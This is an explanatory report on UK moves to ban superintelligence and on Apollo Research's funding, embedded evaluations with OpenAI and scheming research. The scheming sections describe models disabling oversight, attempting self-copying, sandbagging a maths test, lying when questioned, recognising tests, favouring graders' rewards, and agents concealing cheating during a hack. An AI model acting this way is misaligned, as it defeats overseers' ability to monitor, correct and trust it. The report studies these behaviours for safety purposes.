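Peers called for emergency powers of this kind in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The Cabinet Office rejected the idea within days, saying Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little while the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government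 Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI had wanted a full prohibition from the start of its parliamentary campaign and had already presented a draft bill to Downing Street. It wrote the version that reached Parliament with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* lists three aims for the legislation: to prohibit superintelligence in Britain, to monitor and restrict its precursors, and to have Britain begin leading negotiations for an international agreement.

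*Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons' legal news service, Out-Law, describes the bill's main provisions. The bill would make it illegal to develop, deploy or operate AI that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. New criminal offences, punishable by large fines or imprisonment, would enforce the ban on development. The government would also have to seek an international agreement aimed at a worldwide ban.

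The definition contains no measure of intelligence, so it might exclude a system that outperformed every scientist but reliably obeyed instructions, and include a narrower one that could disable the armed forces' communications. This suits a bill about security, but it gives developers little guidance, because they have to decide whether to train a model before anyone can test what it can do. A fixed limit on computing power would be easier to apply, but it would go out of date as developers learned to train more capable models with less of it.

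The stated purposes of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* include preventing superintelligence and monitoring and restricting its precursors. This would let the authorities act before a superintelligent system was finished, but they would have to decide what counts as a precursor. Today's models already write software and find security flaws, and either ability could count as a step towards superintelligence. The law's effect on ordinary AI development would depend on which abilities officials chose to include.

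Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP to make a short speech in favour of a new law. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Three days later ControlAI published the letter from more than 70 MPs and peers, which asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue a treaty. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

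The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for 13 November. Bills like this seldom get far, because they compete for a few Fridays a year and, without government support, a single objection is often enough to stop them. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that MPs often propose them to raise awareness. That was part of Sobel's purpose. He conceded that the bill might not deliver an international agreement but thought it would force the government to confront the threat. The Big Ask is an encouraging precedent, because the government eventually introduced its own climate bill. Burnham's government, however, told reporters that Sobel's bill was not the right approach.

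### What ministers did instead

In July, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister had told the Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth Bill" and used the AI Security Institute to understand the most advanced models. Burnham then gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

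Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that John Buyers, a technology lawyer, thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, but is unlikely to have committed a crime. A developer who bought licences for all the material could still go ahead. Copyright law was also never meant to prevent loss of control, and a change made to benefit the AI industry could remove the obstacle altogether.

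Ministers soon became more willing to legislate on particular risks. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but warned that Britain could not isolate itself from openly distributed models. The same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities against AI systems that evade human oversight. The government would also look at how to report serious incidents and near misses, and prepare for emergencies involving AI agents.

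A government amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations. Smith (2026), in the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted it much more broadly. Smith wrote that if an energy company relied on an American model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and the government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions if it refused. Even on Smith's reading, the amendment would regulate AI companies but not prohibit superintelligence.

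ControlAI's influence on this is difficult to judge. The campaign had been raising loss of control with MPs for almost two years, and had chosen the same bill for its own amendment. But the Hugging Face attack, reports of AI agents attacking government systems in three countries, and a public resignation from Anthropic had also increased the pressure on ministers in the meantime.

In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee supported some of the campaign's complaints. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten gaps in British AI safety law, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. It noted that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee proposed targeted laws and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and called for evidence on how Britain could secure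 a global convention in 2027. One of its eleven members, Chris Bloore, had signed ControlAI's statement.

The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out the larger step in early December. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

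### Would a British ban achieve anything?

A British ban would not bind the companies most likely to build a superintelligence, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. If one of them lost control of a system, the consequences would reach Britain despite the ban. ControlAI accepts this and presents the domestic ban as a first step towards an international one. Browne also thought that Britain could not solve the problem alone, but that it was well placed to lead because it had held the first AI safety summit and set up the first state institute for testing AI.

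The strength of that reply depends on how likely other countries are to follow. A government that has banned something itself can ask others to do so without obvious hypocrisy, but it has little to bargain with if they did not fear what it gave up. Narayan's remark about infrastructure matters here because if Britain cannot build a superintelligence anyway, it would lose very little by passing a ban, and the ban would prevent very little. The ban's value would be almost entirely diplomatic, and Britain could seek a treaty through the G20 without passing the bill first. The bill would add a legal duty to keep seeking one, which a later government could not quietly drop.

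The objection about lost benefits depends on how broad the law is. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union. British businesses need these models, partly to find and repair security flaws before attackers use them. ControlAI responds that its statement distinguishes specialised AI, which it wants to keep, from superintelligence. The models that companies now sell fit neither category well, because they are general systems that do much of the useful work the statement attributes to specialised ones. A narrow ban would not affect these models, but strict controls on precursors might. A company unsure which it faced could decide to launch in Britain last.

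Some supporters want more AI development in Britain as well as protection from its most dangerous form. Berger told Ahmed that success would mean serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails". That is compatible with ControlAI's statement but much weaker than a criminal prohibition. Breese described another division, between legislators who want to prevent a future catastrophe and those more concerned with the harm AI is already doing, for example to people's mental health. Parliament could legislate on both, but the two groups compete for ministers' attention and limited time in the Commons.

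## Apollo Research, from sponsored project to public benefit corporation

Apollo Research tests frontier AI companies' models for scheming, so it needs their cooperation and often takes their money, whereas ControlAI wants to stop those companies from building superintelligence. Marius Hobbhahn, Lee Sharkey and several colleagues launched Apollo in London in May 2023. Sharkey had come from Conjecture, as had Beren Millidge, who soon left Apollo on good terms. *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, 2023) also lists Chris Akin, who ran operations, and the researchers and engineers Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer.

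The founders wanted Apollo to become an outside auditor of frontier models. ARC Evals, the American group now called METR, was already testing models for a wide range of dangerous abilities. Apollo would concentrate on deception. It would study models' inner workings as well as their behaviour, because the founders expected capable models to eventually fool every behavioural test. They promised that if their own tools proved inadequate, they would say so publicly and argue against releasing potentially dangerous models.

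Apollo Research began in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, an American research nonprofit. Open Philanthropy gave the largest of the first grants, $1,535,480, according to its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023). That summer, Apollo Research posted a funding request, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, on the grantmaking site Manifund. The request lists about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 in total from smaller donors. The funding was enough to keep the existing team going for about a year.

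Apollo asked for about $600,000 more to hire three people. Two of Manifund's grantmakers, Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume, agreed to give $300,000 between them. Both worked at Anthropic, whose models Apollo would later evaluate, though the money came from Manifund. Hubinger, who had mentored Hobbhahn, worried that Apollo might grow too quickly and that a small outside group would struggle to get access to the best models.

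### Grants or investors

At the launch, the founders planned to leave Rethink Priorities within a year but had not decided whether Apollo would become a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation. The choice would depend on how much philanthropic money they could raise and whether they could find a product that sold and made AI safer. They would have preferred to rely entirely on philanthropic or public money, because trying to maximise profits from auditing would create "obvious perverse incentives".

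By the time of the Manifund request, Apollo planned to become a public benefit corporation within a year to grow faster and raise money from more sources. Marcus Abramovitch, another Manifund grantmaker, supported Apollo but preferred that it become a nonprofit rather than a company selling audits.

The change took two and a half years. After its first year, Apollo Research (2024) reported seven philanthropic funders and two commercial contracts. Its leaders had spent far more time raising money than they had expected. Some people it wanted to hire or keep had taken jobs in industry because Apollo could not make firm offers quickly enough or match the pay.

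Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) described much the same problem. Apollo had enough money for about nine months and was still looking for a philanthropist who would commit to recurring donations of at least a million dollars. At that point it seemed likely to remain a nonprofit. The new Apollo Research AI Foundation had just gained US nonprofit status, and Apollo expected to leave Rethink Priorities early in 2025.

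### The change of January 2026

On 20 January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It gave growing demand as the main reason, and doubted that a nonprofit could supply evaluations and safety research on the scale customers wanted. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and hoped to shape it. The earlier updates suggest that Apollo also made the change because grants had never been large or regular enough to free its leaders from fundraising. A separate team develops Watcher, the monitoring product Apollo now sells.

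The new company first had to acquire the research and software it meant to use. An American charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose, so it can't give valuable property to a business with private shareholders. The company therefore paid the nonprofit a price set by an outside valuer. If the price was fair, the payment protects the donors whose grants funded the work, but outsiders can't check because Apollo published neither the price nor the valuer's name.

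The company then raised capital to develop products through a seed round (an early sale of shares) led by the San Francisco venture firm 50Y. The other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had wanted to put in more than it was raising, but did not disclose how much it had raised. It also said it had warned philanthropic foundations from the beginning that it might become a company.

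Apollo calls the board seats it reserves for independent directors "mission seats". The board had three seats at the time, and the third was a mission seat. If the board grows to six, the sixth will also be a mission seat.

The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasts of how advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Kokotajlo had been one of Apollo's three official advisers since at least April 2024, and so knows the group well but is not a complete outsider. One director out of three, or two out of six, cannot outvote the others, and Apollo did not mention a veto in its announcement. A mission director can see what the board is doing, object and resign in protest, but a majority that wanted to put profit first could still do so.

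Apollo had not decided what to do with the nonprofit. It said only that the remaining money would go to the nonprofit's mission, for example to building the field of evaluation, research on scheming, or policy on loss of control. The company also works on all of these, and Apollo did not rule out in its announcement that the nonprofit might fund the company's research. If that happened, donors' money would be supporting a business with shareholders, and somebody independent of both organizations would need to judge whether the arrangement was fair.

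### Staff and offices

Apollo grew from seven full-time staff to 15 in about eight months, by May 2024, and hired five more in the next six months. Its London team had about 35 people in 2026, according to a job advertisement. Hubinger had worried about this kind of rapid growth. Apollo replied in 2023 that it had enough ideas but too few people to run experiments, and that it could always pause hiring.

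Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a three-person San Francisco office, which the company hoped to expand to ten or more people by the end of the year. The company also planned to open a Washington office in June, in response to interest from the American government. *Apollo Research (AI Safety Evals) is hiring* (Joping, 2025) had already advertised the group's first job in Washington and its first post for a legal and compliance manager. A later notice, *Apollo Research is hiring*, offered every vacancy in both London and San Francisco.

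The most notable departure was that of Sharkey, who was still chief strategy officer and head of interpretability in December 2024. At that time Apollo hoped to become the leading centre for interpretability outside the frontier companies. Sharkey later joined Goodfire, an American interpretability company. By May 2026 Apollo described its work as research on scheming, monitoring and governance, and interpretability was no longer one of its main programmes.

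### Taking money from the companies it tests

A company that pays for a test of its own model has an interest in the result. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out some of the rules the group uses to try to keep that interest from influencing its work. Apollo generally asks clients to pay the market rate, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry that pays evaluators fairly. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. Outside its evaluation contracts, it takes no grants or investment from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of evaluating it.

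Under these rules, Apollo earns no more when a model passes than when it fails. But a company that dislikes one report can decline to commission the next, and there are only a few frontier companies. In its 2024 updates, Apollo mentioned income from governments and AI companies without giving amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much losing one client would hurt it. The published rules also don't cover two newer conflicts of interest, which could arise if a company under evaluation buys Apollo's monitoring product or if an investor in Apollo owns shares in an AI company.

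Different funding would solve only part of the problem, because even an evaluator that charges nothing needs the company's permission to examine an unreleased model.

### The case for embedded evaluators

OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how these teams used their own methods to assess a particular ability before release. By September 2026, Apollo thought this kind of testing came too late. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that a model can do serious damage inside a company long before the public can use it. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. The attack on Hugging Face arose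 during development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

Public alarm about that attack had already changed the companies' position. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, following a similar pledge from Anthropic.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. For example, if a company claimed that its monitors would catch a model sabotaging the training of its successor, the evaluators would look for sabotage that the monitors had missed. Apollo warned that the arrangement might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight. OpenAI had published its own principles eight days earlier. Under those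 principles, the company would have time to fix problems before evaluators made them public, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

### The agreement with OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

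Apollo's six evaluators will spend their four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions:

- whether training rewards such behaviour
- whether tests can provoke it
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally
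- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to provide selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three questions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. These terms make it hard for OpenAI to quietly suppress an unfavourable result, though readers may sometimes get a conclusion without the evidence they need to check it.

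OpenAI can also request a delay in publication. This is reasonable if a report reveals a weakness that criminals could exploit, because the weakness can be fixed first. But a delay could also keep a warning from the public until after OpenAI has released the model.

The rule on conversations is more restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so the public would know that something was missing but perhaps not what it was.

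An employee with bad news may also hesitate to approach Apollo. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected to this and to the evaluators' lack of access to Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to one another, arguing that employees help evaluators notice what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

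Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because OpenAI had made them voluntarily, but thought they fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce's terms support that view. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Refusing the company's money also does not give an evaluator control over what it can examine. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI still approves its staff and decides on its requests for more access.

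Apollo's safeguards protect fairly well against a client buying a favourable verdict or secretly censoring a bad one. They do much less to limit OpenAI's power to decide what Apollo sees, whom it can freely talk to and whether it returns after four months. If OpenAI withholds something important, Apollo can publicise the restriction or withdraw, but withdrawing would end the access it needs to do the work.

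## What Apollo Research has found about deceptive behaviour in AI models

Apollo Research has shown that many leading models deceive people under some conditions. It has found it harder to establish how often they would do so in ordinary use, partly because newer models often recognise that they are being tested.

### How a scheming evaluation works

To test a model for scheming, Apollo's researchers give it a goal, a reason to deceive someone to achieve that goal, and an opportunity to do so, such as a file it can edit or a question it can answer falsely. They also need a way to score covert action, which means breaking a rule or working against the people in charge while hiding it.

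*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes one of Apollo's tests, in which a model takes a maths exam. The model's stated goal is to advance human progress through mathematical research. It then learns that it will not be deployed if it gets more than half of the answers right. This gives it a reason to hide its ability by answering wrongly.

Researchers run the test with and without the warning and compare the scores. If a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right without the warning and 48 with it, the drop suggests that the model is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, because the questions are equally hard both times. The lower score alone would not be enough evidence, because the model might just be bad at maths.

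Apollo's researchers also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In the maths test, a model sometimes wrote that it needed to do badly. Such statements help distinguish deliberate errors from accidental ones, although the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer.

Researchers can learn whether a model is able to scheme by instructing it to achieve its goal at any cost. To learn whether it tends to scheme, they have to give it a milder instruction, or none.

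### The study of six models

Apollo's first assessments for OpenAI, in August and September 2024, tested abilities that a scheming model would need, such as reasoning about itself and about other people's beliefs. GPT-4o reasoned well about beliefs when it answered questions but poorly when it had to act, so Apollo thought it was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. o1-preview sometimes manipulated data to make its misaligned action look acceptable. Apollo later found that tests of such "precursor" abilities poorly predicted how a model would do in a full scheming test.

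In December 2024 Apollo published the results of full tests in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, by Alexander Meinke and colleagues. "In-context" means that the material a model was given during the test, rather than its training, was the source of both its goal and its knowledge that its developers wanted something else.

The researchers put six models through six tests. In one, the model was told to make public transport more efficient and that nothing else mattered. It then found information suggesting that its developers had a conflicting goal, and it had a chance to disable an oversight mechanism. In other tests, the researchers looked for attempts by the model to manipulate data or copy itself to another server.

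Five of the six models schemed in at least one test: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4o did not scheme in any. In the maths exam, o1 and the two Claude models underperformed on purpose.

When the researchers asked o1 follow-up questions about what it had done, it kept up its deception in more than 85 per cent of its answers. A developer who suspects a model of scheming therefore can't find out just by asking it.

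*A Science of Scheming*, Apollo Research's overview of its work, says that the models schemed "when strongly nudged to pursue a goal", an important qualification that the study's title leaves out. Exceptions were rare, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes underperformed without any such nudge, apparently so that it could remain helpful, an aim it had acquired in training. Developers have since replaced all six models, so the percentages describe systems that few people still use.

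### "Lessons from a Chimp"

Apollo works with the AI Security Institute, but in July 2025 twelve of the institute's researchers criticised the whole field of scheming research, including Apollo's study. Summerfield and colleagues compared the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Stories like this excited researchers until Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and funders then abandoned the work.

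The critics also thought researchers studying scheming relied too much on striking examples. They mentioned an Apollo research note about Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Apollo itself warned was less rigorous than a published paper. Other people tend to leave out such warnings when they cite the work. In an earlier study, three Apollo researchers gave a model control of a share portfolio, put it under pressure and gave it an insider tip. The model sometimes traded on the tip and hid this from its manager. The researchers described the result only as proof that such behaviour could happen, not as an estimate of how often it would.

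Many studies also lacked a suitable comparison. If researchers treat perfect behaviour as the baseline, they will count every lapse as a sign of scheming, even though some are just mistakes or random variation. The maths exam avoids this problem because it compares each model with itself. The transport test is more vulnerable, because a model told that nothing else matters may be following its instructions. The critics suggested a harmless equivalent, in which a model is instructed to recommend one dessert and then reads that another is better. Nobody would consider the model dangerous if it wavered between the two.

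The critics also objected to the language Meinke and colleagues used when they wrote that models "understand that they are scheming". They compared a language model to an actor who can play a gangster, which is little evidence of how the actor behaves off stage.

Summerfield and colleagues also anticipated the objection that a single example is enough if the worst case is a catastrophe. They answered that researchers cannot tell a real tendency from a fluke without repeating a test, just as one wrong line call does not show that a tennis player cheats. They conceded that their comparison fails in one respect, since AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months, and that researchers might sometimes need to publish quickly.

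Another objection was that a model able to scheme is dangerous whatever its tendencies. The critics thought this danger was smaller, because people can tell a fully obedient model what to do. That is true only if the person giving the instructions is careful and means well. A sales manager who tells an agent to hit a target at all costs is giving it much the same prompt as Apollo did, probably without wanting it to lie. The criticism shows that the 2024 study cannot be used to estimate how often models scheme in normal use, but it does not disprove Apollo's claim that they were capable of scheming.

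### Training a model not to scheme

Apollo's next large study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, addressed some of these criticisms. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI published it in September 2025. They measured how often the same models took covert actions across many situations, before and after training intended to stop such actions.

Deliberative alignment is a method of training a model to recall and reason about written principles before it acts. The principles here were to avoid deceiving people or acting covertly, and to raise a problem openly if the model could not follow its instructions honestly. Ordinary safety training may teach a model only which answers people like. The researchers hoped that a model that had learned reasons for behaving well would also do so in new situations.

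The researchers therefore tested the models on tasks very unlike the training material, using 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments in total. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13 per cent of cases before the training and 0.4 per cent afterwards.

Some of that fall may have come from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In their chains of thought, models often mentioned that the task looked like a test of their alignment. The researchers found evidence that this awareness caused models to act covertly less often, and that its absence caused them to do so more often.

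A model's measured rate of covert action can fall simply because it suspects more often that it is being tested. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10 per cent of the cases it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 20 per cent of the time, its overall rate is 8 per cent. If training makes it suspect a test 90 per cent of the time but changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 1 per cent, although the model is just as likely as before to act covertly when it believes the situation is real.

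These figures are invented, and nobody knows how much of the real fall this explains. Schoen and colleagues said they could not rule out that awareness was partly responsible. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI later added that the training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. The study is good evidence that the training reduced covert actions in tests, but weaker evidence about how a model would behave at work in a company, where nothing about the task suggests a test.

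### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness has become a recurring problem in Apollo's assessments of new models. The table lists selected findings from Apollo Research's overview.

| Date | Model | Apollo's finding |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, early version | More strategic deception than in any frontier model Apollo had studied |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Deceptive in some scenarios; regularly reasoned about the purpose of the tests |
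| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Evidence of sandbagging and of strong evaluation awareness |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo declined to give a formal assessment |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Near-perfect scores on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, above human results |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage |
| May 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | The highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen |
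| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models used for comparison |

Many of the models can tell a test from real work, which makes the low rates in 2026 less reassuring. A good result may mean that a model is honest, or that it behaves well when it thinks someone is watching. Apollo can try to make its tests more realistic, but a more capable model may notice smaller clues.

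Summerfield and colleagues thought the term "evaluation awareness" claimed too much. In one of the studies they discussed, models read transcripts and judged which came from tests. This doesn't show that a model is aware of its own situation, just as an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing where its own computer is. The objection applies less to the 2025 results, because recognising a test affected what the models did. Even if "awareness" is the wrong word for this, evaluators can't assume that a model's score reflects how it would behave outside a test.

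### From testing models to a science of scheming

In May 2026 Apollo Research announced that evaluating current models had become its second priority. It now wanted to know whether future models would have misaligned preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences would fail. Researchers cannot answer either question by testing current models. Apollo expected reinforcement learning on long tasks in particular to cause problems, since it might reward subtle deception, rule-breaking and the pursuit of resources. Apollo still planned to run evaluations, partly to get ideas for research.

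*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provided the first major result of this programme. In reinforcement learning, the rewards come from a grader, an automated process that scores the model's output. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intended, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, the two kinds of model behave identically.

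To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test. So they proceeded as follows:

1. They produced two sets of artificial documents. One described OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty and the grader as rewarding completed tasks. The other reversed the two.
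2. They trained one copy of a model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model could finish the work only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

The models were versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. An early version broke the promise in 40 per cent of cases if it had learned that the grader rewarded completed tasks, and in 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78, meaning that the late version's conduct depended much more on its beliefs about the grader.

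The team also ran 14 coding evaluations in which the authorities supposedly disagreed about trivial matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader rather than users or developers. When the disagreement was between two other authorities, training hardly changed the results. This comparison is the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues had asked for, and it suggests that training increased the grader's influence in particular rather than just making the models easier to persuade. Another experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. A version that had learned to cheat on tests for a higher score shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

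On one set of tests, the two o3 versions acted to please graders in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts but wrote about graders in only 30 to 32 per cent, so reading the models' reasoning would have revealed only part of this behaviour.

OpenAI never released these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed their behaviour. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations. On 4 December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This does not refute the o3 figures, which came from a different model and training run. Outsiders cannot repeat the original experiment without OpenAI's unpublished versions, but the one outside attempt on an open model is a reason not to assume that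 reinforcement learning always has this effect.

### Why unwanted traits spread in training

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and the American nonprofit Redwood Research proposed a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It is meant to explain why reinforcement learning spreads traits that nobody asked for, such as the reward-seeking it may have produced in o3. The framework describes the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can look for the cause of a bad trait before trying to suppress it.

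A group at Cambridge had published a closely related idea a month earlier, and its central equation is short. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that the spread of a trait follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that anyone can identify from a model's answer, the equation reduces to

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

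where T is the average level of the trait, s is the amount of it in a particular answer, and ω is the factor by which one step of training changes the probability of that answer. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the answers that training makes more likely also tend to have more of the trait.

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user (s = 1) and half do not (s = 0). The grader rewards only correct answers, but the flattering ones are correct more often. One training step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of each plain answer by 0.8. The covariance between s and this multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50 to 60 per cent, although the grader never rewarded flattery. If all or none of the answers flattered the user, the covariance would be zero and the share would not change.

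Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question included a user's hint, which might be wrong, and the grader rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely predicted how the model's tendency to follow wrong hints changed during training. This supports the equation as a description, but pleasing a user in an arithmetic quiz is very different from scheming.

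Apollo's main question is which traits gain an advantage as companies train models on more kinds of task. A trick that works in one coding exercise is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader will reward can help on every task. The December framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a study of a simplified mathematical model, reaches a similar conclusion. In that model, reward-seeking could be very rare at the start and still dominate by the end if the training was varied enough. If this also holds for real systems, developers face a difficult choice, because varied training is one of the ways they make models more useful.

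### Hobbhahn's evidence to the Senate

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, raised these concerns on 30 September 2026 at a United States Senate subcommittee hearing prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Chris Painter of METR testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their cybersecurity skills, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the test.

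The incident is relevant to the dispute over contrived experiments because OpenAI had designed the test to measure the agents' skill at hacking, not to tempt them into concealment. By the critics' standards, one incident is still an anecdote, and it doesn't show how often models hide misconduct. But it makes it harder to argue that they do so only when researchers write a scenario that encourages it.

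Hobbhahn told the senators that models were becoming more capable faster than researchers were improving the tools to monitor and control them, and called the recent incidents "our warning shots". As evidence of the pace, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) compares two attempts by Claude models to speed up the code for training a small AI model. The code ran three times as fast after the May 2025 attempt and 52 times as fast after the April 2026 attempt. Hobbhahn also warned that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

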